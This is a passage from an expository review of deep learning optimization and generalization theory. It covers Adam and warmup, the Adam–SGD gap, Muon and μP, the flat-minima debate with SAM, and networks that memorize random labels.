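At the first step, $\hat m_1$ is $g_1$ and $\hat v_1$ is $g_1^2$. Ignoring the tiny $\varepsilon$, the step is $\eta\,g_1/|g_1|$, which has size $\eta$ whatever the size of the gradient. With $\eta = 0.001$, a weight with a gradient of 1,000 and a weight with a gradient of 0.001 both move by 0.001. Later steps shrink when successive gradients disagree. If a gradient of 1 is followed by one of −1, the second step is about $0.05\eta$. Kingma and Ba saw the rough limit of $\eta$ on each step as an advantage, because it makes a sensible learning rate easier to guess.

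Their proof covered convex losses, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in, and they noted that it did not apply to neural networks. In 2018 Reddi and colleagues showed that the proof fails even for convex losses. Suppose the gradient for one weight is 3 at every third step and −1 at the other two. The gradients sum to 1 over each cycle of three steps, so the weight should fall. With $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=0.1$, Adam divides the large gradient by a much larger number than it uses for the small ones. The three steps are about $-1.05\eta$, $+0.76\eta$ and $+0.97\eta$, so the weight rises by about $0.68\eta$ per cycle.

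Those settings are far from the defaults, but Reddi et al. proved that a counterexample exists for the defaults too. Most people kept using Adam anyway, so the convergence guarantee can't have made it popular.

### Early uses of warmup

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.1 was slightly too large to start training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, so they trained at 0.01 for about 400 steps and then switched to 0.1. A footnote adds that the network reaches similar accuracy without this warmup, after a slow start of several epochs. A few months later, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) reported that a ResNet with a redesigned building block did not need the warmup, an early sign that the need for warmup depends on architecture.

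Warmup mattered more once people trained with large batches. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, cut the time to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 29 hours to one by spreading batches of 8,192 images over 256 processors. They followed the linear scaling rule, which raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Their batch was 32 times larger, so the learning rate rose from 0.1 to 3.2. One large step then has nearly the same effect as 32 small ones if the gradient barely changes over the small steps, which is a poor assumption at the start of training, when the network is changing fast.

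| Batch size | Warmup | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | constant rate of 0.1 for 5 epochs | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | gradual rise to 3.2 over 5 epochs | 23.74% |

Constant warmup did worse than no warmup, because the error spiked when the rate jumped to 3.2 and training never fully recovered.

The same month, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gave a schedule for Adam. For a model of width $d$, the learning rate at step $t$ is

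$$\eta_t = d^{-0.5}\cdot\min\!\left(t^{-0.5},\; t\cdot 4000^{-1.5}\right)$$

In the original Transformer schedule, with a model width of 512, the learning rate rises linearly to about 0.0007 at step 4,000 and falls to half that by step 16,000. Transformers can fail badly without warmup. *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a German-to-English translation model reached a training loss below 3 with warmup but got stuck at around 10 without it. In the run without warmup, the distribution of the model's gradients was distorted within ten updates.

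### Why the first steps must be small

*A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) traced the instability of large-batch SGD to the fully connected layers at the end of an image network. Freezing those layers gave the same stability as warmup in a VGG and two ResNets.

Liu and colleagues looked for a cause in Adam itself. Adam multiplies each weight's average gradient by $1/\sqrt{\hat v}$, which at the first step is $1/|g_1|$. If $g_1$ is a random number centered on zero, it is often very close to zero, and $1/|g_1|$ has infinite variance. The variance falls as $\hat v$ averages over more batches, and is over 100 times larger with the equivalent of 5 batches than with 500. On this account, warmup keeps steps small until $\hat v$ is reliable.

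They tested this with a variant that updated only $v$ for the first 2,000 steps and kept the weights fixed, and it trained properly without warmup. Raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-4}$, which also limits the variance, prevented the worst failure but gave a much higher loss than warmup did. Their optimizer, RAdam, corrects for the variance with a formula, so users don't have to choose a warmup length.

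Adam's first step shows a weakness in the theory. When $1/|g_1|$ is enormous, the gradient it multiplies is tiny, so the update still has size $\eta$. Ma and Yarats made a similar objection in October 2019, arguing that what matters is the size of the update and that a simple untuned warmup does about as well as RAdam. The theory also doesn't explain why warmup helped SGD in Goyal's runs, since SGD has no $v$ to estimate. The 2,000-step experiment shows that a better running average helps, but it doesn't show that variance is the reason.

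In 2020, Xiong and colleagues attributed the need for warmup mostly to the transformer's layout. The original design applies layer normalization after adding a layer's output to its input. When they moved the normalization to the layer's input, the model could train without warmup. Researchers had found a similar result for redesigned ResNets in 2016.

Gilmer and colleagues (2021) observed that sharpness, a measure of the loss's curvature, falls during warmup, so a learning rate above the stability limit at the start of training can be below it later. Changes to the architecture or initial weights may therefore reduce the need for warmup by lowering the early curvature.

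Kosson and colleagues (2024) asked in what sense the first updates of a small GPT model are too large. They measured an update's size by its length, by the angle through which it turns the weights and by how much it changes the network's internal representations. Limiting the length only partly removed the need for warmup. Controlling the other two worked better, which suggests that even a short update is too large if it disrupts what the network computes.

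### Curvature that falls with the loss

None of this proved that warmup makes training faster. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, consider the earlier explanations fragmented and probably about secondary benefits. They assume that curvature is limited by how far the loss $L$ is above its minimum $L^*$:

$$\text{curvature} \le H_0 + H_1\,(L - L^*)$$

With $H_0=10$ and $H_1=20$, the curvature can be as high as 210 when the loss is 10 above the minimum, so the largest safe learning rate is about 0.01. When the loss is 2 above the minimum, the curvature is at most 50 and the largest safe rate is 0.04. A learning rate that follows this limit rises as the loss falls, as in warmup.

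A network with two weights shows where such a pattern could come from. Suppose its output is $uv$, its target is 1, its loss is $(1-uv)^2$, and both weights start at the same value near zero. The sharpness falls from about 2 to 1 as $uv$ grows to 0.5, then rises to 4 as $uv$ approaches 1, so both the early fall and the later progressive sharpening occur in this model.

The assumption provably holds for some simple networks, including a one-layer transformer, under conditions on their weights. In language models with 70 to 410 million weights, Alimisis and colleagues found that estimated curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss for much of early training. In the 70-million-weight model, curvature began rising at the same loss for every learning rate and both ways of setting the initial weights. The common practice of scaling initial weights according to depth made the initial sharpness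 higher, which may be part of why transformers need warmup.

Alimisis's group proved that gradient descent converges faster with a rising learning rate than with any fixed one. Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, and in special cases their speed-up grows in proportion to the number of steps. The schedule Alimisis's group derived matched tuned linear warmup on language and vision models, but one of its parameters needs tuning, so researchers still can't use the theory to predict how much warmup a new model needs. The group's proof also applies only to plain gradient descent. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) studies warmup for norm-constrained optimizers, a family that includes Muon.

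### Heavy-tailed noise and rare words

Until about 2018, SGD with momentum was the standard choice when accuracy mattered most, and people used Adam mainly for quick comparisons. In the RAdam experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with SGD classified 69.9% of ImageNet images correctly, against 66.5% with Adam. The ranking reversed for transformers, and Xiong's group reported that transformer language models could not be trained with SGD at all.

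In December 2019, Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues offered an explanation for why Adam trains transformers better than SGD. The noise in a transformer's gradients is heavy-tailed, so a batch occasionally produces a gradient far larger than usual, whereas the noise in convolutional networks is close to a bell curve. SGD's step is proportional to the gradient, so one such batch can undo a lot of progress, while Adam's steps stay near the learning rate $\eta$.

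In 2023, Kunstner and colleagues removed the gradient noise by training on the full batch. Adam's lead over SGD remained, and it grew as the noise shrank, whereas it should have narrowed if noise were the cause. They suggested that the lead comes instead from Adam's similarity to sign descent, which moves every weight by a fixed amount in the downhill direction, much as Adam does at its first step.

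In 2024 Kunstner's group proposed that Adam outperforms SGD on language models because a few words are very common and a great many are rare. If a weight matters only for a token that appears once in every 10,000, its average gradient is about 10,000 times smaller than if the token appeared everywhere, and SGD moves it that much more slowly. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves the weight at full speed. In the group's experiments, SGD lowered the loss on rare tokens much more slowly than Adam. A gap between the optimizers also appeared on images when some classes were rare, and it vanished when the classes were balanced.

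### No single cause

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on text, images, genomes and molecules, tuning the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers. They trained a transformer on human DNA, which has a vocabulary of five symbols, four of them about equally common. SGD's final loss was still about 11% worse than Adam's. In predicting a property of molecules, a task with no classes, it was 20% worse. The gap can therefore occur without rare tokens. Rare tokens may not be enough to cause it either, since the gap on Kunstner's imbalanced images shrank by about 93% with a modernized vision transformer and clipping of large gradients.

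Attention isn't necessary for Adam's lead either. Replacing it with a type of convolution in a language model left SGD 10% behind Adam, compared with 8% for the original model. Using Adam only for the final layer and SGD for the rest removed 69% of the original gap, and using Adam only for the embeddings removed 33%. Both layers have a set of weights for each token, so rare words probably do account for part of Adam's lead on text.

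Small changes in design can also reverse the ranking on the same data. The experimenters turned a ResNet-50 step by step into something close to ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and trained each version for one epoch on a large image dataset:

| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 |
| With layer normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 |
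| With a smoother nonlinear function as well | 6.275 | 6.306 |
| With depthwise convolutions as well | 6.071 | 6.791 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 |

Batch size matters in nearly all of these settings. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) had already found that SGD matches Adam on language models if the batches are small enough. It even beat Adam on a model with a billion weights, trained for 850,000 steps with 16 sequences per batch. With large batches SGD still learns, but it needs many more steps. The small-batch result is of little use to a company that spreads large batches over thousands of processors, but the earlier theories have trouble explaining it. Small batches are noisier, so the noise theory predicts a larger gap between SGD and Adam there, and Srećković and colleagues found that the other theories don't directly explain the result either.

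In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SGD usually did better at small batch sizes and Adam did better above a crossover batch size, which was largest for images. They explain this by comparing theoretical bounds for SGD with normalized steps and for sign descent, which stands in for Adam. The comparison depends on a ratio $r$, which for a simple bowl-shaped loss is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. By these bounds, SGD is better at every batch size if $r$ exceeds $d^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the number of weights in the model. Otherwise, Adam is better either at every batch size or above a crossover.

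With a million weights, the dividing line is 100. If the steepest direction has a curvature of 50 and the others add up to 500, $r$ is 11 and Adam does better at large batches. If every direction is equally curved, $r$ is a million and SGD does better. All three outcomes occurred in experiments. Adam led at every batch size on DNA, for example, while SGD still led at 65,536 images per batch with a ResNet-50. But the experimenters used the results to sort networks into these cases, and comparing bounds doesn't settle which method is faster. The theory can't yet predict the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD on a new network.

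### Muon

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in all the directions it acts on. If an update has strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions, Muon replaces them with values close to 1. Developers of large models have since adopted several variants of Muon. Most implementations still use Adam for the embeddings, normalization layers and final layer, including the two where Adam helped most in the hybrid experiments.

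A second successful optimizer has so far mostly added to the puzzle instead of helping theorists work out what good optimizers have in common. Simon and colleagues write that it "remains fundamentally unclear" why some optimizers work better than others, and their open problems include why Adam and Muon consistently beat SGD on large language models. The small-batch results show that this advantage is not universal, but the question remains for training as companies actually do it.

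### A recipe that came from theory

The explanation for maximal update parameterization (μP) came before the recipe itself. Under the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a rate tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. μP addresses this problem.

A neuron that adds up $n$ inputs shows why. If the inputs are all of about size 1 and Adam changes each weight by $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the loss, the neuron's output changes by about $\eta n$. A neuron with 8,192 inputs therefore changes its output 32 times as much per step as one with 256, and needs a learning rate 32 times lower to change it by the same amount. The first layer is an exception, because its number of inputs is set by the data and doesn't grow with the network.

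Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked this out for whole networks. They wrote quantities such as the learning rate as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, $\eta = \eta_0\cdot n^c$, and asked which exponents $c$ give sensible training at infinite width. Exponents under which training neither explodes nor has no effect give either lazy or rich training. μP is the choice that gives rich training and lets every layer change as much as possible without exploding.

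The theory predicts that the best $\eta_0$ hardly depends on width. In 2022 Yang and colleagues confirmed this in transformers, then tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training run. But the theory's guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at the finite widths people use.

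How much credit the theory deserves is in dispute. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon's paper, calls such scaling rules the notable exception in a field with few practical results, but argues that people could have found them through experiments or simple toy models. In the comments, the reviewer adds that Yang obtains much of the result from linear networks. The one-neuron calculation supports the reviewer's argument, since it gives the right exponent for most layers in a few lines. But a short derivation is easier to find once the answer is known, and it is still theory. The objection is stronger against the heavy mathematics than against reasoning about width before running experiments.

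### Dates

For warmup:

- First sighting: December 2015, with the 110-layer ResNet.
- Recognition: June 2017, when Goyal and colleagues measured what goes wrong without warmup at large batch sizes.
- Tested mechanism: October 2018, a lag of 1.3 years, when freezing the last layers of image networks replaced warmup. The first such test for Adam followed in August 2019.
- Predictive account: open, with a lag of 9.5 years by December 2026. The theories of 2025 give the shape of the schedule but leave a parameter to tune.
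- Settled: open, also with a lag of 9.5 years. High early curvature connects several of the explanations, but nobody has shown how much each contributes.

For Adam's advantage over SGD:

- First sighting: December 2014, when Kingma and Ba found that Adam often did better on networks their proof did not cover.
- Recognition: December 2019, when Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues asked why Adam wins on transformers.
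- Tested mechanism: February 2024, a lag of 4.2 years, when Kunstner and colleagues created and removed the gap by changing the balance of classes. Undercut explanation: heavy-tailed noise as the main cause, which the full-batch experiments contradicted in April 2023, after 3.3 years.
- Predictive account: open, with a lag of 7 years by December 2026.
- Settled: open, also with a lag of 7 years. The gap depends on data, architecture and batch size together, and no theory combines them.

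## Flat and sharp minima

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit its training data equally well, but some predict new data better than others. According to the flat minima hypothesis, the better ones lie in flat regions of the training loss, where the loss barely changes if the weights move a little. Researchers still disagree about how often this is true and, when it is, whether flatness explains the better predictions.

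The usual intuition is that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. Suppose the minimum shifts by 0.1 in some direction. If the curvature in that direction is 2, the test loss at the trained weights rises by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01. If the curvature is 100, it rises by 0.5.

### The coding argument

The idea that flat minima generalize better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1994 NIPS paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. Later papers usually cite the longer journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997). The argument relies on the minimum description length principle, which holds that models that take fewer bits to write down tend to generalize better. The weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits of precision than those at a sharp one.

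To count the bits, they drew a box around a solution, inside which the training error stays below a tolerated level. If weight $i$ can move by $\Delta w_i$ in either direction, the description length is

$$B = -\sum_i \log_2 \Delta w_i$$

A weight that can move by 0.5 takes 1 bit to specify, and a weight that can move by only 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. A network with 1,000 weights would take 1,000 bits in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

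Their training method added an estimate of $B$ to the training error. In one test, networks learned from 200 noisy points to predict which side of a line a point was on. Even a perfect method would misclassify 9.27% of new points. Ten networks trained the ordinary way did 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points worse than that, while ten trained with the new method did at most 0.25 points worse. The new method effectively switched off all but one of the hidden neurons.

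Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted a minimum to be flat and also equally flat for every weight, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out. Most later measures of flatness dropped the second condition.

### Large and small batches

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) revived the hypothesis that flat minima generalize better, to explain why networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. Both batch sizes fitted the training data almost perfectly. To measure sharpness with less computation than finding the largest Hessian eigenvalue, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and recorded the rise as a percentage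 of one plus the original loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
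| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Keskar's group proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima. To support this, they trained with small batches and then switched to large ones. When they switched late enough, the large-batch run settled in a flat region and had high test accuracy.

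One of their own experiments suggests otherwise. When they added flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The accuracy gap had closed, but most of the difference in sharpness remained, with large-batch sharpness still at 469.

Large-batch training also moves the weights less far. In Keskar's experiments, small-batch solutions ended 3 to 10 times farther from the starting weights than large-batch ones, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) also noted a difference in distance. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, cites experiments in which the generalization gap came from making too few weight updates and disappeared when the number of updates was adjusted.

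### One function at two points

The main counterargument came six months after Keskar's paper, from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A network with two weights, much like the one in the warmup case, is enough to show it. The network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and its loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, and at both of them the network returns its input unchanged. At any such minimum the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue are

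$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = w_1^2 + w_2^2$$

The sharpness is therefore 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. No test set could tell the two networks apart.

The same trick works on ordinary networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero, as the rescaling in the prime-number example showed. Dinh's group proved that if the loss has some curvature at a minimum of such a network, that minimum has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp. A good solution can therefore be rewritten to be sharper than a given bad one.

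Measuring flatness by the size of the low-loss region fails for a different reason, which is that the region can be infinitely large. In the two-weight example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever $w_1w_2$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of this strip between $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10$ has an area of about 0.46. So does the part between 10 and 100, and every tenfold range after that, so the total area is infinite. Dinh's group proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of a network with one hidden layer is also infinitely large, so by this measure all of these minima are equally flat.

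Dinh et al. accepted that, among the solutions ordinary training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. They found no similar construction that works against one of Keskar's measures, which takes the highest loss only within a random 100-dimensional subspace of the weights.

### Replies to the rescaling argument

One reply is that training doesn't end up at such points. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples "pathological" and reports that sharpness and test accuracy are highly correlated in its own experiments. In the two-weight network, for example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant, so a run that starts with two small positive weights ends near (1, 1) and never near (10, 0.1). A learning rate of 0.1 would also rule out (10, 0.1), because the sharpness there is above the stability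 limit of 20.

This reply defends the correlation between sharpness and generalization, but not the claim that sharpness affects generalization. Rescaling the trained network's weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises its sharpness fiftyfold without changing any prediction. So on Woodward's account of causation, sharpness in the ordinary sense can't be what makes the network generalize.

The other reply is to correct the measure. Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021, which measures sharpness by moving each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight example, this multiplies every entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it belongs to. All four entries become 1 at both points, so the corrected sharpness is 2 at both. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that in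 a classifier that has already fitted its training data, the growth of the output scores described under grokking still drives adaptive sharpness toward zero. One remedy is to divide the scores by their spread before measuring sharpness.

### Three large comparisons

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. They varied seven training choices, including batch size, learning rate, depth and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). Three values for each choice gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset supplied the rest. They trained every network to the same loss, so that no measure could score well just by reflecting how closely each network had fitted its data.

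They ranked the networks by each measure and by the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. Kendall's $\tau$ compares two rankings and is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. A measure that detected only a network's depth would have had a $\tau$ of 0.36, so they added a stricter score, $\Psi$, which compares networks that differ in a single training choice and averages over all seven choices. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on $\Psi$.

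| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Sharpness, in a generalization bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Sharpness measures did best overall. The adjusted measure's $\tau$ of 0.48 means it put about 74% of pairs in the right order. It worked well when only the learning rate changed ($\tau$ = 0.76) but poorly when only the dropout rate did (0.15). Jiang's group described the controlled score as a small step toward finding causes, and noted that they had tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets.

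Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should hold across the whole range of conditions it claims to cover, and that a good average can hide complete failures. For each comparison they changed one thing, such as going from three layers to four, trained both versions with ten random seeds, and checked whether a measure predicted which version would generalize better. They did this about 1.6 million times with 24 measures. Every measure was wrong for all seeds in at least one comparison. One flatness measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.

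A single bad comparison among hundreds is enough to fail this standard. Some flatness measures still did well on average, as they had in Jiang's study. But the two studies together suggest that flatness is only a rough indicator of generalization in small image networks, with exceptions nobody can predict.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger models and found even less correlation with test error. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. Most had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the flatter versions did worse on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of image. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04,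 even on sentence pairs where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

To test whether size or architecture was responsible, they returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalized better. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation was only 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another, and for the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

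One explanation for why flatter minima perform better in some settings and worse in others is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Larger learning rates lead to flatter solutions, as the edge of stability would suggest. They often help a ResNet trained from scratch, so flatness correlates with good performance there. In fine-tuning, a large learning rate can destroy useful features the model already has, so flatness correlates with poor performance on unfamiliar data.

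### Sharpness-aware minimization

If flat solutions are better, training could aim for them directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, did this by minimizing the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)$$

Their method, SAM, approximates this in two steps. It first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill along the gradient and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with that second gradient.

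SAM improved accuracy in every CIFAR comparison. A wide ResNet's error fell from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. SAM computes two gradients per step, so Foret's group also trained the ordinary runs for twice as many epochs and compared SAM with the better result.

These gains are the best practical evidence for the hypothesis, but it isn't clear that SAM works by reducing sharpness. With $\rho = 0.05$, the highest nearby loss in the two-weight example is 0.0026 at (1, 1) and 0.125 at (10, 0.1). SAM's objective is therefore much lower at (1, 1), even though the two networks make identical predictions. Foret's group also left part of the exact gradient out of their approximation to save time. Including it should have minimized the objective more accurately, but in an initial experiment it made the results worse.

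Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three kinds of case in two-layer networks, depending on the data and the architecture. In the first, they proved that the flattest solutions generalize. In the other two, some of the flattest solutions don't generalize. Methods like SAM also fail in one of these, but in the other they surprisingly still find solutions that generalize. Low sharpness can't explain that success, because the bad solutions are just as flat.

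### Recent work on both sides

Two papers argue against treating flatness as a general sign of quality. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalization. In artificial classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes made a minimum sharper even when the network generalized perfectly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that the usual explanation ignores the amount of data, and suggests that flat minima may generalize poorly when data is scarce.

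The second paper also describes an argument for flatness that helps make sense of the first paper. If small changes to the weights don't alter how a network classifies nearby points, its decision boundary probably lies well away from the data. That is good when the classes are far apart. When they are close together, an accurate boundary has to run close to the data, so the task may require a sharp minimum.

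Other researchers still defend or use the hypothesis. A 2025 paper by Ting Han and colleagues, cited in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026), uses grokking to argue that flatness is necessary for generalization. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) develops a way to reduce an upper bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues. It acknowledges the rescaling objection but gives more weight to the many applications in which flatter minima coincided with better results.

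### Why the dispute has lasted

Researchers have no agreed measure of flatness. Andriushchenko's group compared 12 versions on CIFAR-10 alone, and evidence against one version doesn't rule out the others. Different versions can rank the same two solutions in opposite orders. In the group's example, a linear model, each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are then flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sum of 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, with a maximum of 1 against 0.5. Average sharpness is the better guide when only a few features matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when all of them do, so someone choosing a measure would have to know this about the data in advance.

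The hypothesis also makes a causal claim, which people have tested mostly with correlations. A clean experiment would change flatness and nothing else. Rescaling the weights does this for ordinary sharpness, and generalization doesn't change. But a measure that ignores every such rescaling can change only if the network's function changes, so some other difference in the function could explain the result. Experiments with SAM have the same weakness, because SAM changes the whole course of training. A more convincing test would be to fix a measure in advance and check whether it predicts test error on new architectures and datasets.

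### Dates

- First sighting: 1994, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that networks in flat regions generalized better. The journal article followed in January 1997.
- Recognition: September 2016, with the large-batch experiments of Keskar and colleagues, 19.7 years after the journal article.
- Tested mechanism: by July 2023, when Wen and colleagues proved that flatness implies generalization in some two-layer networks. The lag is at most 6.8 years from 2016, or 26.5 years from 1997. SAM's gains came in October 2020, but SAM changes more than sharpness. Refuted version: ordinary sharpness as the cause of poor generalization, which the rescaling argument ruled out in March 2017, after 0.5 years.
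- Predictive account: open, with a lag of more than 10 years from 2016 by December 2026, or almost 30 from 1997. No measure of flatness reliably predicts test error on networks of a new kind.
- Settled: open, with the same lags. Corrected measures have survived the rescaling argument, but nobody has shown which of them, if any, captures a cause of generalization.

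## Why networks with more parameters than data generalize

The flat minima hypothesis is one attempt to answer the broader question of why networks with more weights than training examples predict new data well, when they could simply memorize the training data. In a 1995 essay about papers he had refereed for NIPS, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterized neural networks don't overfit.

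In December 2014, Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro trained networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error kept falling even after the networks were large enough to fit the training data perfectly. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* recounts, they suspected that training favors solutions with small weights, and that what a network can fit is limited more by the size of its weights than by their number. On that view, classical theory only needed a better measure of complexity.

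### Networks that fit random labels

In November 2016 Zhang and colleagues reported what happens when there is nothing to learn. They gave every training picture a random label and trained standard networks on the result, with the same settings as before. These are the results for two versions of Inception, all without data augmentation:

| Data and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
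| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| ImageNet, random labels, with dropout and weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |

The ImageNet network had memorized about 1.2 million pictures, each with an arbitrary label from 1,000 classes. Zhang's group reports only that random labels lengthened training by a small constant factor. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the factor at 1.5 to 3.5.

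The networks could also fit pictures made of noise, and did so faster than they fitted real pictures with random labels. This may be because noise pictures differ more from one another than photographs of cats do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So a network can memorize wrong labels and still learn the pattern in the rest.

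Ordinary regularization didn't explain the difference either. On ImageNet with true labels, Inception's test accuracy was 77.84% with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with none of them. The drop is large, but 59.80% is still about 600 times better than guessing. The one exception to the easy memorizing was AlexNet, an older image network, which failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

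### What the experiments rule out

The two CIFAR-10 runs use the same architecture, images, optimizer and settings. Test accuracy is 14 points below training accuracy in one run and 90 points below in the other. Any bound on this gap computed only from what the runs share must be the same for both, so it must be at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the run that generalized.

This rules out the main classical measures as explanations. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples to which a class of models can assign every possible labeling. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in the class can match random labels, on average. If a network matches them perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is about 1, the maximum, which makes the bound trivial. Uniform stability measures how much a model's loss can change when one training example is replaced. It is a property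 of the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so it fails too. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, two of the paper's five authors, had used stability the year before to explain why SGD generalizes.

Ordinary training produced the networks that fit random labels, so a defender of the classical theory can't reply that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can represent. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, its author suggests that the results would have supported the theory if the networks had needed perhaps 100 times as many steps to fit random labels, or couldn't have fitted them at all.

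The experiments don't rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the final weights. They also don't show why training on true labels finds a solution that generalizes.

Noisy labels also prevent any bound on the gap between training and test error from shrinking toward zero as data accumulates, if the model fits its training set perfectly. When 10% of labels are wrong at random, in the training set and in new data alike, such a model has zero training error but at least 10% error on new examples. The gap is therefore at least 10 points, even with a billion training examples.

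### Counting the possible networks

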